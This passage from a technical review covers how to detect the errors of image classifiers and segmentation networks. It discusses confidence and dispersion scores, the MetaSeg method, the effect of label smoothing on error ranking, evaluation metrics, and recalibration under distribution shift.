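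On 14 networks trained on CIFAR-10, averaging the outputs over altered copies raised the AUROC of confidence from 0.920 for a single output to 0.939, but it gave no gain on a separate group of 13 networks. *RAT* (2025) reports that another score, the robust radius, beats confidence on many benchmarks.

Other detectors use the network's features, the values in the layer before the logits, but the evidence on whether this helps is conflicting. In *ShiftGuard*'s test, adding a feature distance to confidence and entropy lowered the AUROC from 0.924 to 0.881. Shin and Kim's detector also uses a feature distance, and it improved slightly on confidence, for example from 0.853 to 0.858 for ConvNeXt-B. Their method first removes the main directions of variation, which mostly repeat what confidence already measures. It then tunes the weight of the two signals on validation data, giving confidence up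 to 95% of the weight on strong networks. A feature distance can help a little, but a poor choice of distance or weight can easily make detection worse.

### Learning the score from labelled errors

One can fit a second, simple model to predict whether the network is wrong, instead of choosing a formula. In *Utilizing Network Features to Detect Erroneous Inputs*, Gorbett and Blanchard (2020) trained a linear classifier on the sorted softmax probabilities and the network's features. Sorting puts the largest probability first whichever class it belongs to, so the classifier can learn from the shape of the distribution.

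Their detector reached AUROCs of 0.973 on CIFAR-10 and 0.941 on ImageNet. These figures are not comparable with those above, because the errors included corrupted images, images from unknown classes and deliberate attacks as well as ordinary mistakes. An accurate network also makes few ordinary errors for a detector to learn from. The CIFAR-10 network, for example, misclassified only 475 test images.

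Semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns a class to every pixel of an image, largely avoids this shortage because a single street scene contains dozens of predicted objects, many of them wrong. In *Prediction Error Meta Classification in Semantic Segmentation* (2018), Rottmann, Colling and colleagues used these examples to learn which predicted objects are false. A follow-up, *Detection of False Positive and False Negative Samples in Semantic Segmentation* (2019), named the method MetaSeg.

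### How MetaSeg works

The network outputs a softmax distribution for each pixel. Rottmann and colleagues compute the normalised entropy and the gap measure of each distribution, which gives two heat maps of the image. They then group neighbouring pixels with the same predicted class into segments, such as one car or one stretch of pavement, and average each heat map over each segment.

Dispersion is nearly always high along the edge of a segment, where one object meets another, even if the prediction is right. The method therefore averages the interior and the boundary separately. A pixel belongs to the interior if all eight of its neighbours are in the same segment. A square of 3 × 3 pixels has one interior pixel and eight boundary pixels, while a square of 100 × 100 has 9,604 and 396. A plain average over all pixels would make the small square look uncertain just because most of its pixels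 are on the boundary.

Each segment gets 15 features:

- the mean entropy and the mean gap measure, each over the whole segment, the interior and the boundary
- the number of pixels in the whole segment, the interior and the boundary
- the whole size and the interior size, each divided by the boundary size
- the whole and interior means of both measures, multiplied by the corresponding relative size

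Some of these features are redundant. For instance, a segment's total size is the sum of its interior and boundary sizes. Because of this and three similar relations, only 11 features are independent. The detector also receives the segment's average class probabilities, because predictions of some classes are wrong more often than others.

Intersection over union (IoU) measures the quality of a predicted segment. It is the number of pixels the segment shares with the true object, divided by the number that belong to either or both. An IoU of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 means the segment overlaps no true object of its class.

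Rottmann and colleagues adjust the IoU to avoid penalising a segment for pixels that another predicted segment covers. Suppose a lamp post splits the prediction for a 100-pixel tree into segments of 60 and 38 pixels, and the prediction misses the other two pixels. The ordinary IoUs are 0.60 and 0.38, although the prediction is nearly perfect. The adjusted values are 60/62 and 38/40, or 0.97 and 0.95. The adjustment never changes whether the IoU is zero.

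They fit two models to the features. The first is a logistic regression that predicts whether a segment overlaps a true object at all. With $x_i$ for the features of segment $i$, $y_i = 1$ for some overlap and 0 for none, and $\tau$ for the logistic function, it minimises

$$\sum_i \big[-y_i \log \tau(w^\top x_i) - (1-y_i)\log\big(1 - \tau(w^\top x_i)\big)\big] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert_1$$

The last term pushes the weights of unhelpful features to exactly zero, so gradually reducing $\lambda$ shows which features matter. The printed formula misplaces a logarithm in the second term. The second model is an ordinary linear regression that predicts the adjusted IoU itself.

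### Results on street scenes and brain scans

For street scenes, Rottmann and colleagues used the 500 validation images of Cityscapes, a dataset of photographs taken from cars. They tested two versions of the segmentation network DeepLabv3+, an accurate one built on Xception65 and a faster but weaker one on MobilenetV2. For brain scans, they used BraTS2017, a collection of magnetic resonance images with tumours, and trained a 2D and a 3D network. They fitted the models on half of the data, tested them on the other half, and averaged the results over ten random splits.

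The table gives test results in percent. "Majority" is the accuracy of always guessing that a segment overlaps a true object. $R^2$ is the share of the variance in adjusted IoU that the linear regression explains.

| Data and network | False segments | AUROC, all features | AUROC, mean entropy | Accuracy | Majority | $R^2$, all features | $R^2$, mean entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
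| Cityscapes, Xception65 | 25 | 87.7 | 77.9 | 81.9 | 74.9 | 75.0 | 49.0 |
| Cityscapes, MobilenetV2 | 42 | 86.8 | 76.7 | 78.9 | 58.2 | 81.5 | 49.1 |
| BraTS2017, 2D network | 12 | 91.9 | 86.7 | 89.4 | 88.3 | 84.2 | 77.3 |
| BraTS2017, 3D network | 14 | 91.6 | 86.7 | 88.4 | 86.4 | 79.6 | 72.9 |

The full set of features beats mean entropy in every row. Rottmann and colleagues acknowledge that choosing $\lambda$ by accuracy on the test half slightly biases the classification results. The results barely change without the penalty, so this bias is small.

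For Xception65, the detector caught 6,851 of the 11,331 false segments and missed the other 4,480 (40%). Together with the accuracy, these counts imply that it also flagged about 3,700 of the 33,900 segments that overlapped a true object, so about a third of its warnings were false alarms.

For MobilenetV2 it missed only 15% of the false segments. The AUROC is slightly lower than for Xception65, so the lower miss rate comes from the threshold, not from better ranking. Both detectors flag a segment when its estimated probability of being false is above 50%, which happens more often for a network that produces more false segments. A user who cares most about catching errors can lower the threshold and accept more false alarms.

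The threshold also explains why the brain-scan results look good by AUROC but poor by accuracy. The detector ranks segments far better than chance, but few of them cross the threshold for being called false. Always guessing "overlap" would be right for 88.3% of the 2D network's segments, because that share overlaps a tumour region. The detector is right for 89.4%, or about 240 more of the 22,242 segments.

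### Where the improvement comes from

Much of the improvement over mean entropy on Cityscapes comes from the gap measure. For Xception65, the mean gap measure had a correlation of −0.85 with the adjusted IoU, compared with −0.70 for mean entropy. Squaring a correlation gives the $R^2$ of a regression on that feature alone, so the mean gap measure explains about 73% of the variance, nearly as much as the 75% for all the features together. For the weaker MobilenetV2, it explains 72%, and the other features raise this to 81%.

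The choice of measure hardly matters for whole images because only the order of the scores counts. It matters much more here because averaging over pixels makes the scores' numerical values count too. Suppose a network assigns probability 0.5 each to road and pavement at every pixel of a segment. The gap measure is then 1 at every pixel, but with the 19 classes of Cityscapes the normalised entropy is only $\log 2/\log 19 = 0.24$. In the brain scans, which have four classes, it would be 0.5. This is consistent with the much better performance of mean entropy there.

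Segment size also contributes a lot. *Uncertainty Measures and Prediction Quality Rating for the Semantic Segmentation* (2019) extended the method to street scenes processed as nested images at several resolutions. Relative segment size alone predicted with 77.3% accuracy whether a segment was false, only 2.3 points less than all the features together. Such a detector partly learns that small, ragged segments are often false. For predicting the IoU, variants of the gap measure were again the most useful, making up four of the first six features selected.

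The definition of a false segment also leaves out some very poor predictions. For example, a predicted car of 1,000 pixels that overlaps a real car by a single pixel counts as true. The linear regression is more informative about such cases. Its typical error on the IoU scale is 0.18 for Xception65 and 0.13 for MobilenetV2.

### Objects the network missed

MetaSeg rates only the segments the network predicted. If a network labels a pedestrian as road, there is no pedestrian segment to rate. The pedestrian's pixels may raise the road segment's dispersion a little, but averaging over thousands of road pixels hides the effect.

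*MetaFusion* (2019) deals with this in two steps. The first makes the network more likely to predict rare classes by dividing each pixel's class probabilities by how common the classes are. Suppose a pixel has probabilities of 0.85 for road and 0.15 for person, and that roads cover 30% of all pixels and people 1%. The ratios are 2.8 and 15, so the pixel is now classified as a person. This recovers missed people but also produces many false detections. The second step uses a MetaSeg-style detector to select which of the additional segments to discard. The detector uses gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, instead of the logistic regression.

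*False Negative Reduction in Semantic Segmentation under Domain Shift using Depth Estimation* (2022) finds additional objects by estimating the distance to each part of the scene, using this to separate foreground from background, and combining the result with the ordinary segmentation. A detector based on mean dispersion and segment shape again filters the candidates. Both methods use dispersion to remove false objects and another source of information to find missed ones.

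The approach also works for lidar point clouds, where a sensor measures distances with laser pulses and a network assigns a class to each measured point. *False Positive Detection and Prediction Quality Estimation for LiDAR Point Cloud Segmentation* (2021) computes entropy and probability differences for each point and averages them over segments in an image-like view of the scene. It then predicts which segments are false and estimates each segment's adjusted IoU, much as MetaSeg does for photographs.

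### Confident errors

Measures of dispersion cannot flag a wrong prediction whose softmax output looks like that of a correct one. In Kalita and Singh's tests, about 600 of the 1,000 images in a run received a confidence of at least 0.9, and about 15 of those predictions were wrong. A user who accepted every prediction in this group would accept all 15 errors. The logit margin still separated right from wrong predictions within the group with an AUROC of 0.773, so even very confident outputs contain some information about errors.

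Shin and Kim point out that any score computed from the logits gives the same value to two images with the same logits, even if one prediction is right and the other wrong. More labelled data or a better formula can't fully solve this problem. Their feature distance can sometimes tell such images apart, because it measures how much an image resembles correctly classified training images of the predicted class. It fails when a misclassified image looks typical of the predicted class.

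## Does better calibration make errors easier to detect?

Better calibration does not in itself make errors easier to detect. Recalibrating the top score with a strictly increasing function doesn't change how predictions rank by confidence, so the same ones still look riskiest. Label smoothing usually lowers calibration error, but it makes confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Calibration and error detection improve together when a method makes the score a better indicator of which answers are wrong, as some training methods and fitted error detectors do.

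### What recalibration changes

A strictly increasing map changes neither the AUROC nor the risk-coverage curve, as the ten predictions in the first section showed, but it can make a threshold easier to interpret. If the confidences are calibrated, a user who wants only answers with at least a 90% chance of being right can set the threshold at 0.9. Otherwise, the user first has to find out which score corresponds to that chance.

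Some recalibration maps do reorder predictions. The spline of Gupta and colleagues did so on the ten predictions when it had six knots, and temperature scaling can when there are more than two classes. Take one input whose top class has a single rival 0.8 logits behind, and another whose top class has four rivals, each 2 logits behind. All other classes are too far behind to matter. The two confidences are

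$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.8/T}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1}{1 + 4e^{-2/T}}$$

Suppose one input has a single rival class whose logit is 0.8 below the top logit, and a second input has four rivals, each 2 below. At $T = 1$ their confidences are 0.69 and 0.65, so the second input looks riskier. At $T = 0.5$ they are 0.83 and 0.93, so the first looks riskier. The order switches at $T = 1.2/\log 4$, or about 0.87. As $T$ approaches zero, only the closest rival matters, and confidence ranks inputs by their logit margin, the gap between the top two logits. Ranking by the margin itself gives the same order at every temperature.

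Reordering helps if the new temperature brings the confidences closer to the true chances of being right, but the temperature with the lowest log loss may not give the best ranking. Cattelan and Silva tested this on their 84 ImageNet classifiers, using 5,000 images to tune each method and 45,000 to evaluate it. The table shows two of the networks and an average over all 84. The error measure, NAURC, is 0 for a perfect ranking and 1 for a random one. The average counts only improvements above 0.01, because a user can always revert to plain confidence.

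| Score | EfficientNet-V2-XL | VGG16 | Average improvement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence | 0.440 | 0.184 | – |
| Confidence, $T$ fitted to log loss | 0.351 | 0.185 | 0.037 |
| Confidence, $T$ fitted to the ranking | 0.196 | 0.184 | 0.058 |
| Logit margin | 0.194 | 0.205 | 0.055 |
| Normalised top logit | 0.169 | 0.202 | 0.069 |

The recommended normalised score, in the last row, reduces the EfficientNet's ranking error by 62%. For VGG16, an older and less accurate network, no score improves noticeably on confidence. In total, 58 of the 84 networks benefited.

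Cattelan and Silva had expected overconfidence to cause poor rankings, but their results contradicted this. Networks with very high confidences tended to rank their answers well, while those with more moderate confidences gained most from the new score. Cattelan and Silva suspected that label smoothing and mixup contributed to the poor rankings, because both make networks less confident. Fitting the temperature to log loss gave the best calibration but only small ranking gains. Normalising the logits before applying a softmax gave much larger ranking gains, but it did little for calibration and sometimes harmed it.

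### Label smoothing in a controlled test

Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) tested the first of these possible causes directly in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*. They trained a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer on ImageNet, and a DeepLabV3+ segmentation network on Cityscapes street scenes. They changed only the smoothing strength $\varepsilon$ between runs of the same network, and left out mixup and similar techniques that alter the labels. For ImageNet, they used 10,000 held-out images for tuning and 40,000 for evaluation.

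Smoothing slightly lowered the error rate when the networks answered every case. But as the networks answered fewer cases, the smoothed ones soon had higher error rates than the network trained on plain log loss, and stronger smoothing widened the gap. When at most 1% of the accepted ImageNet answers could be wrong, the smoothed networks could answer almost no cases, despite their higher accuracy overall.

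In one Cityscapes scene, the smoothed and unsmoothed segmentation networks both labelled part of a pavement as road. Those pixels were among the unsmoothed network's uncertain predictions, but the smoothed network assigned them extremely high confidence.

Xia and colleagues then mixed the 40,000 photographs with 50,889 sketches of the same ImageNet classes and accepted the most confident 10% of answers. The networks had not trained on the sketches. The table shows how many of the accepted answers were wrong.

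| Smoothing $\varepsilon$ | ResNet-50, photographs | ResNet-50, sketches | Transformer, photographs | Transformer, sketches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 94 of 7,940 (1.2%) | 74 of 1,148 (6.4%) | 90 of 8,529 (1.1%) | 35 of 559 (6.3%) |
| 0.1 | 174 of 7,422 (2.3%) | 296 of 1,666 (17.8%) | 158 of 8,229 (1.9%) | 102 of 859 (11.9%) |
| 0.2 | 225 of 6,808 (3.3%) | 549 of 2,280 (24.1%) | 196 of 7,927 (2.5%) | 161 of 1,161 (13.9%) |
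| 0.3 | 258 of 6,726 (3.8%) | 647 of 2,362 (27.4%) | 254 of 7,618 (3.3%) | 294 of 1,470 (20.0%) |

The photograph columns are also points on the ordinary ImageNet risk-coverage curves, because the same threshold applies to every photograph. With smoothing at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the ResNet accepted slightly fewer photographs than without smoothing but made nearly twice as many errors on them. The number of misclassified sketches it accepted rose fourfold.

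Smaller tests on CIFAR-100, two tabular datasets and IMDb film reviews gave similar results. The effect was weaker on the tabular data, and the curves were noisy because accurate networks make few errors on small test sets. The tabular and review tests also used a very large $\varepsilon$ of 0.6. On ImageNet, entropy and the Gini index became worse at detecting errors, much as confidence did, so switching to another measure of dispersion doesn't avoid the problem.

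### Why smoothing harms the ranking

If a network learned the smoothed targets perfectly, its ranking would not change, because smoothing moves every true probability the same fraction of the way towards $1/K$. Xia and colleagues therefore look for the cause in how training treats inputs that the network has not learned well. Write $\pi_k$ for the true class probabilities. The label-smoothing gradient minus the log-loss gradient, for logit $z_k$, is

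$$\big[p_k - (1-\varepsilon)\pi_k - \tfrac{\varepsilon}{K}\big] - \big[p_k - \pi_k\big] = \varepsilon\Big(\pi_k - \frac{1}{K}\Big)$$

For the top logit this equals $\varepsilon(1 - P_{\text{error}} - 1/K)$, where $P_{\text{error}}$ is the probability that the predicted class is wrong. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so smoothing lowers the top logit more when the prediction is more likely to be right. If two predictions start with the same confidence, the one more likely to be right therefore loses more confidence.

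For a single label, if the network predicts the labelled class, smoothing shrinks that class's lead over every other class by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon$. If the network predicts a different class, smoothing lowers the labelled class's score, so the wrong class's lead over it grows by the same amount.

The trained networks showed a matching pattern. Among ImageNet predictions with the same confidence, the smoothed ResNet had higher top logits on its wrong answers than on its right ones. For the network trained on log loss, top logits were distributed about the same way for right and wrong answers.

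The gradient argument has a weakness, however, because the subtraction depends on the scale of the two losses. Dividing the smoothed loss by $1 - \varepsilon$ turns it into the ordinary log loss plus a penalty, with $\beta = \varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$. The penalty's gradient is

$$\beta\Big(p_k - \frac{1}{K}\Big)$$

This depends only on the outputs, so it has the same effect on right and wrong predictions that have the same outputs. The division acts like a change in the learning rate, of about 11% for $\varepsilon = 0.1$. That change matters even less for the transformer, because its optimiser, AdamW, largely cancels the scale of the gradients. The difference between right and wrong predictions in the formula of Xia and colleagues therefore comes partly from how they wrote the loss. Their measurements don't depend on the formula, but the formula alone probably doesn't explain them. Smoothing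 also gives easy and hard training images the same finite target, as an earlier section described, and this probably contributes to the measured results.

### Why normalising the logits helps

At the same softmax confidence, wrong answers tend to have higher top logits than correct ones. Softmax probabilities don't reflect this difference, because adding a constant to all the logits leaves them unchanged. Dividing the largest logit by the norm of the logits does capture it. Xia and colleagues prove that if all the logits are positive and not all equal, adding a positive constant to them lowers this ratio. With the Euclidean norm, for example, the logits 2, 1 and 1 give 0.82, while 3, 2 and 2 give 0.73, although the softmax probabilities are the same.

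In practice, they subtract the mean logit before computing the score. This cancels any constant added to all the logits, so the proof doesn't strictly apply. In their networks the mean was already close to zero, and the extra height was mostly in the few largest logits. Suppose there are 1,000 classes, the two largest logits are 10 and 8, and the rest are near zero. With the exponent $p = 5$, which worked best for their ResNet-50 at $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the normalised score is 0.945. Raising the two largest logits to 12 and 10 increases confidence from 0.85 to 0.88 but lowers the normalised score to 0.935. The score therefore penalises high top logits, which are more common among errors in a smoothed network.

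Normalisation brought the smoothed networks close to those trained on log loss, without changing their slightly better accuracy at full coverage. It made little difference to the log-loss networks, whose top logits carried little extra information about errors. Xia and colleagues also found that many networks with unexpectedly poor rankings in earlier benchmarks, including Cattelan and Silva's, had been trained with label smoothing. This would explain why normalisation helps only some networks.

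### Does the entropy penalty do the same?

The confidence penalty of Pereyra and colleagues adds $\beta p_i(\log p_i + H)$ to the gradient of logit $i$. Like the rescaled form of label smoothing, this term depends only on the outputs. The gradient argument therefore gives no reason to expect only one of the two methods to harm the ranking.

The strength of the entropy penalty and label smoothing may matter more. With ten classes, an entropy penalty with $\beta = 0.1$ lets confidence come much closer to 1 than label smoothing with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ does, so easy images can still score higher than hard ones. With $\beta = 1$, the penalty keeps confidence far lower. A weak penalty should therefore harm error detection less than typical label smoothing does, while a strong one could harm it as much or more. This is a prediction from the loss functions, because the main experiments on label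 smoothing and error detection described here do not include the entropy penalty.

### Earlier tests of calibration methods

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, had already found that many popular calibration methods make errors harder to detect. They trained four kinds of network on CIFAR-10, three times each. The table gives the AUROC of confidence for detecting errors, in percent.

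| Network | Log loss | Mixup | Label smoothing | L1 norm | Focal loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-110 | 90.76 | 86.93 | 81.89 | 87.19 | 90.70 |
| Wide ResNet | 93.24 | 91.18 | 85.30 | 91.08 | 91.86 |
| DenseNet | 92.87 | 91.17 | 84.45 | 91.40 | 92.31 |
| ConvMixer | 92.02 | 90.25 | 86.01 | 88.35 | 91.32 |

Log loss is best in every row, and label smoothing scores 6 to 9 points lower. Focal loss reduces the score much less. On the ResNet-110, it cut the ECE from 4.14% to 1.60% while the AUROC stayed almost the same. So calibration can improve a lot without making the ranking worse.

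In the same experiments, Zhu and colleagues also report the share of errors accepted by a threshold that accepts 95% of the right answers. Mixup lowered this share on all four networks, for example from 45.0% to 41.2% on the ResNet-110. Label smoothing changed it by no more than about two points in either direction. Among the least confident answers, these methods therefore separate errors from right answers about as well as before, or better. The AUROC falls because more errors end up among the confident answers, which fits the risk-coverage curves of Xia and colleagues.

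Zhu and colleagues attribute the loss to underconfidence on right answers, partly because mixup and label smoothing raised the ECE measured on those answers alone. That evidence is weak because accuracy among right answers is 100% by definition, so even a perfectly calibrated network has a positive ECE there unless it is fully confident in every one. Their confidence plots are more convincing because they show that label smoothing increases the overlap in confidence between right and wrong answers.

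They also tested temperature scaling, which slightly worsened error detection when they fitted the temperature on validation data. Even the best temperature for the test data gave a negligible gain, much as in Kalita and Singh's tests. The EfficientNet in the first table improved much more, so the result depends on the network. The follow-up *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) reports that many methods designed to detect inputs from unknown classes also make ordinary errors harder to detect.

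### Training that improves both

Zhu and colleagues noticed that late in training the AUROC of a ResNet-110 fell while its accuracy was still rising. Stopping early would have kept the higher AUROC but lost accuracy, so they looked instead for flat minima, where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. They reasoned that if such changes don't alter a correct prediction, the predicted class probably scores well above the others.

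They combined two existing techniques, stochastic weight averaging and sharpness-aware minimisation. The first averages the weights from several points late in training, and the second reduces the worst loss within a small neighbourhood of the current weights.

On the ResNet-110, the combination raised the AUROC from 90.8% to 93.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 85.0% to 87.2% on CIFAR-100. The ECE fell from 4.1% to 0.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 15.7% to 3.4% on CIFAR-100. Both measures improved for all four network types on both datasets. The Brier score improved too, so the gain isn't just a rescaling of the confidences.

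The flatness explanation remains a hypothesis, because the two techniques also change the network in other ways. Xia and colleagues trained their transformer with sharpness-aware minimisation, and label smoothing still harmed the ranking.

### Which measure should judge error detection?

The AUROC ignores how often the network is wrong, which can be misleading when comparing networks. Suppose a better network gets the least confident of our ten predictions right, with the same confidence of 0.55, and everything else stays the same. Its error rate is equal or lower at every coverage, but the AUROC falls from 0.81 to 0.63 because the corrected error was the easiest to detect.

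This doesn't explain the label-smoothing result on CIFAR-10. Zhu and colleagues' figures imply an error rate of about 6% for the ResNet-110 both with and without smoothing. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), for which lower is better, also rose from 0.010 to 0.025.

The AURC does take accuracy into account, but this makes it hard to compare across problems. As Cattelan and Silva point out, a value of 0.05 could come from a perfect ranking by an inaccurate network or from a random ranking by a network with a 5% error rate. Subtracting the best AURC that the network could achieve gives the excess AURC, which still depends strongly on accuracy. They therefore divide by the excess of a random ranking:

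$$\text{NAURC} = \frac{\text{AURC} - \text{AURC}_{\text{best}}}{\text{error rate} - \text{AURC}_{\text{best}}}$$

For the ten predictions, the AURC is 0.128 and the best possible value is 0.065. With an error rate of 0.30, the NAURC is 0.27.

*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) argues that the AURC and the other existing measures that cover all thresholds fail basic requirements for a comprehensive evaluation. Its alternative, the AUGRC, replaces the error rate among answered cases with the share of all cases that the network answers wrongly. The difference lies in how much each error counts. Let $t$ be a prediction's position in the ranking, from 0 for the most confident to 1 for the least, and let $e(t)$ be the error rate at that position. Then

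$$\text{AURC} = \int_0^1 e(t)\,\log\frac{1}{t}\,dt, \qquad \text{AUGRC} = \int_0^1 e(t)\,(1 - t)\,dt$$

An error one percent of the way down the ranking counts 6.6 times as much as one in the middle under the AURC, but only twice as much under the AUGRC. A few very confident mistakes can therefore dominate the AURC. The AUGRC also has a simple relation to the AUROC. With an overall error rate $\bar e$,

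$$\text{AUGRC} = \bar e\,(1 - \bar e)(1 - \text{AUROC}) + \frac{\bar e^2}{2}$$

For a fixed network, the AUGRC and the AUROC therefore always rank scores in the same order. This weakens an objection by Cattelan and Silva, who avoid the AUROC because it can rank scores differently from the AURC. Across networks, higher accuracy also improves the AUGRC. In the example with the corrected mistake, the AUGRC improves from 0.085 to 0.080 while the AUROC gets worse.

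The AURC's emphasis on confident errors suits a user who accepts only very safe answers, since those errors matter most to them. But such a user can directly measure the largest coverage that meets their required error rate. If two risk-coverage curves cross, which system is better depends on the coverage, and no single area can show this. The AUGRC paper suggests restricting the area to the relevant part of the curve when some error rates or coverages don't matter.

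### When the goals agree

A score that equals the true probability that an answer is wrong, given everything the detector can observe, is calibrated and gives the best ranking available from that information. A detector fitted to labelled errors with log loss, such as a logistic regression on entropy, the logit margin and other features of the softmax output, as in MetaSeg, is trained to estimate this probability.

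Suppose 1,000 predictions all have a confidence of 0.80, and 800 are right. Confidence is calibrated but can't rank these predictions, so its AUROC among them is 0.5. Now suppose half of them have one close rival class and are right 70% of the time, while the other half have several weak rivals and are right 90% of the time. A detector that distinguishes the two groups can assign them error probabilities of 0.30 and 0.10. These probabilities are still calibrated, but they raise the AUROC to 0.66 and lower the Brier score for whether an answer is right from 0.16 to 0.15.

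A logistic regression error detector with an unpenalised intercept is calibrated on average over its fitting data, because its fitted error probabilities add up to the actual number of errors. It may still be overconfident for some cases and underconfident for others. A recalibration map fitted on separate data can correct miscalibration that varies with the detector's score.

For a network trained with label smoothing, the top logit would be a natural feature to add to the regression, since it carries information about errors that the softmax discards. The regression could then learn its weight and still output a probability.

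Giving errors extra weight when fitting the detector, as people may do because errors are usually rare, inflates its scores. If 5% of answers are wrong and the weights make errors count as much in total as right answers, the weighting multiplies the odds of an error by 19. An answer with a true error probability of 5% then gets a score of 50%. The ranking may be just as good, but the scores need correcting before they can be used as probabilities.

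## Do the methods hold up when the data or the models change?

Recalibration works well when new data resemble the calibration set, but it can do harm when they differ a lot. Confidence penalties often help on changed data, but they usually make networks underconfident on ordinary data. Some recent image networks complicate both findings because they are underconfident to begin with.

### Why the calibration set has to match

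A recalibration map estimates $r(s)$, the average accuracy over all inputs that receive confidence $s$. If the mix of inputs changes, this average can change even if the network's accuracy on each kind of input stays the same. In the previous section's example, half the predictions with a confidence of 0.80 had one close rival class and were right 70% of the time, while the rest were right 90% of the time. If the first kind makes up 80% of the predictions at this confidence in the new data, accuracy falls to $0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.74$, and a network that was calibrated becomes overconfident by six percentage points.

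This is covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the relation between an input and its label does not. The usual correction weights each calibration example by how much more or less common such inputs are in the new data. In the example, the weights are 1.6 and 0.4, and the weighted accuracy is 0.74, the correct value. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) points out that this requires the calibration data to cover every kind of input that occurs later. If all the calibration photographs are sharp, for example, there are no blurred ones to give more weight.

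Under label shift, the class frequencies change but the inputs within each class look the same. Suppose a two-class network is calibrated on data with 50% positives and gives a case a probability of 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1. If only 10% of the new cases are positive, the odds shrink by a factor of nine and the true probability is 0.31. The correction subtracts 2.2 from every case's log-odds. Platt scaling could do this with its offset, but temperature scaling can't because it has no offset.

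### Recent image networks that are underconfident

Ovadia and colleagues (2019) found that temperature scaling often fails under even moderate distribution shift, according to Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) in *Beyond Accuracy*. They also showed that calibration can get worse even where accuracy is partly preserved, according to *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026). Minderer and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, were more optimistic, finding that newer designs such as vision transformers were better calibrated and coped better with shift.

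Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, tested whether this progress continued. They compared three recent ImageNet classifiers (ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT) with three older ones (a ResNet-50, a vision transformer and a Swin Transformer). They used 10% of the ImageNet validation images for recalibration and the rest for testing. The recent networks were more accurate but worse calibrated. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, compared with 81.8% and 0.038 for the vision transformer.

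The recent networks were underconfident. If ConvNeXt was underconfident at every score, its mean confidence was only about 77%. Underconfidence is easy to correct on ordinary data. Temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016 and the vision transformer's to 0.021, though it barely helped the Swin Transformer. Splines and isotonic regression did better than temperature scaling on all six networks.

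Hekler and colleagues then tested the networks on copies of the ImageNet images with 19 kinds of corruption, such as fog, blur and compression, at five levels of severity. As severity increased, the ECE of the older networks rose steadily, but the recent networks' ECE fell even though they became less accurate. Distribution shift tends to raise confidence relative to accuracy, which at first cancels some of the recent networks' underconfidence.

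On ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs collected by the original procedure, ECE again fell for the recent networks, by 0.022 to 0.037, and rose for the older ones, by 0.016 to 0.051. On ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassifies, the older networks became much worse calibrated, while the ECE of the recent ones changed little.

### When recalibration does harm

Temperature scaling raised EVA's ECE by 0.018 at severity 4 and by 0.034 at severity 5. Every other recalibration method also worsened its calibration at these levels. On real photographs, recalibration worsened EVA's calibration on both ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-A. It improved ConvNeXt's calibration on ImageNet-V2 but worsened it on ImageNet-A. The ResNet and the older vision transformer became better calibrated on both datasets.

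Simple arithmetic explains most of this pattern. Let $g$ be mean confidence minus accuracy on ordinary data, and suppose a shift adds $s$ to this gap. The gap on the shifted data is then $g + s$ without recalibration and $s$ with it, because recalibration removes $g$. If the network is overconfident, $g$ is positive, so recalibration always helps. If it is underconfident, recalibration makes the gap larger once $s$ exceeds half the original underconfidence, which would be 0.047 for ConvNeXt.

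The harm can start even earlier, because sharpening a distribution adds more confidence to hard images than to easy ones. If the top class has a probability of 0.9 and 999 other classes share the rest equally, a temperature of 0.7 raises the confidence by 0.10, to nearly 1. If the top class starts at 0.5, the same temperature raises it by 0.45, to 0.95. This could explain why recalibration harmed ConvNeXt on ImageNet-A, although Hekler and colleagues describe the network as still underconfident there.

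The advantage of flexible maps also shrank as the corruption became more severe. For the vision transformer at severity 5, temperature scaling beat both splines and isotonic regression. A spline fits the details of the accuracy curve on the calibration set, and these details help little once the curve changes.

Graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a graph such as a citation network, have a similar problem. *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) describes them as often underconfident on ordinary data and argues that existing recalibration methods fail when the data change.

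### Medical images

Hekler and colleagues also fine-tuned four of the designs on medical images: breast ultrasound, skin lesions, retinal scans and chest X-rays. The two convolutional networks, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were more accurate and better calibrated than the two transformers on all four tasks. Recalibration worked about as well on skin lesions as on ImageNet, but less well on the other three tasks. Temperature scaling was more reliable than splines or isotonic regression, the reverse of the ImageNet result.

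Small calibration sets may explain part of this reversal. The ultrasound collection has only 780 images, so if a tenth of them serve as the calibration set, each piece of a six-knot spline covers about 16 predictions. But this can't explain the reversal on the retinal scans, because that collection has more than 100,000 images.

When Hekler and colleagues corrupted the skin images, calibration error rose with the error rate for all four designs, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. They conclude that the unusual behaviour on ImageNet comes from how the networks were trained, especially pretraining on huge collections of similar photographs, and not from the designs. They did not separate the effects of pretraining, data augmentation and regularisation.

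### Satellite images

Lehmann and colleagues (2026) showed that recalibration and abstention can both fail badly. They took 16 pretrained networks, trained a new last layer for each of four satellite and aerial image datasets, and fitted a temperature to 400 clean images. They then added simulated clouds, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images.

At the third of five cloud levels, temperature scaling raised the average ECE slightly, from 0.400 to 0.403 for networks pretrained on satellite images and from 0.241 to 0.251 for those pretrained on ordinary photographs. Both groups had an average ECE below 0.04 on clean images, so the method had almost nothing to correct on the clean calibration set. The networks' calibration ranking on clean images was almost unrelated to their ranking under cloud.

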